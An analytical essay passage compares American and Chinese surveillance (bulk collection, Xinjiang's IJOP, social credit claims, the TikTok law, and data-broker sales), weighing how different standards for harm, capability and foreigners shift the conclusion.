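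The first charge is largely sound where it concerns foreigners. Edward Snowden's documents showed very large-scale collection, and foreigners abroad have much weaker legal protection than Americans. "Indiscriminate" describes the bulk programmes better than Section 702, under which the agency has to select targets. Outsiders cannot check the hacking charge, though states commonly spy on each other's infrastructure.

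But the foreign ministry's criterion also applies to China. If it is wrong to collect data on people who are not suspected of anything, the Xinjiang platform is clearly wrong, and it affects China's own citizens, who have no independent court to complain to.

The evidence strongly supports American officials' accusations of repression in Xinjiang, but mostly doesn't support their claims about China's social credit system. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision, for their part in the repression. Leaked police documents support the charge of mass detention, and in 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The social credit system does not match Vice President Mike Pence's description of it in a 2018 speech as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling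 virtually every facet of human life".

A third American charge is that Chinese companies cannot protect users' data from the state. This was part of Congress's reason for requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The charge is accurate about Chinese law, but the case against TikTok rested mostly on what Beijing could demand, not on proof that it had obtained Americans' data through the app.

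Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also restricted the sale of Americans' bulk sensitive data, including precise locations, to buyers linked to China and five other countries. Brokers can still sell the same kind of data to ICE. The US government can defend the difference by arguing that its agencies answer to courts and Congress while China's do not. That is a legitimate general reason, but courts and Congress currently see little of these purchases.

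### What holds under any weighting

Some conclusions hold however an analyst weighs the seven questions. For the individual, Xinjiang's IJOP is worse than the American purchases on consequences, the possibility of leaving and remedies. The purchases may cover more people, but they would be the worse case only if an analyst gave that one fact extraordinary weight. American police can obtain data on a person's movements without a court's approval, so living in a democracy is not by itself a protection. Chinese citizens have meaningful rights against companies but hardly any against the police, and Beijing's defenders and its critics each tend to mention only half of this.

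Comparing advertising companies with police states depends on whether small harms to many people add up. Suppose tracking does one unit of harm to each of the 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps, and a police state detains a million people. The detentions are worse in total only if each one does more than 3,500 units of harm. Most people would probably rate a year in a camp far above that, and many philosophers deny that any number of minor annoyances can outweigh it. But the answer changes if the harm from tracking includes damage to elections, which is much larger and harder to measure.

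A second choice is whether to count what a collector can do or only what it has done. Under Pettit's definition, a database of everyone's movements is already a form of domination if any future government could use it, while under a harm-based definition it becomes a problem when someone misuses it. If analysts count capability for China but only proven misuse for the United States, part of the large difference they find will come from using different standards.

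The comparison also depends on how much weight foreigners get. American surveillance looks much better when judged only by how it treats US residents than it does to a German or a Brazilian, who can't vote for Congress. Chinese officials tend to stress how the United States treats foreigners, while American officials tend to stress how China treats its own citizens. An analyst has to judge both countries on their treatment of both groups.
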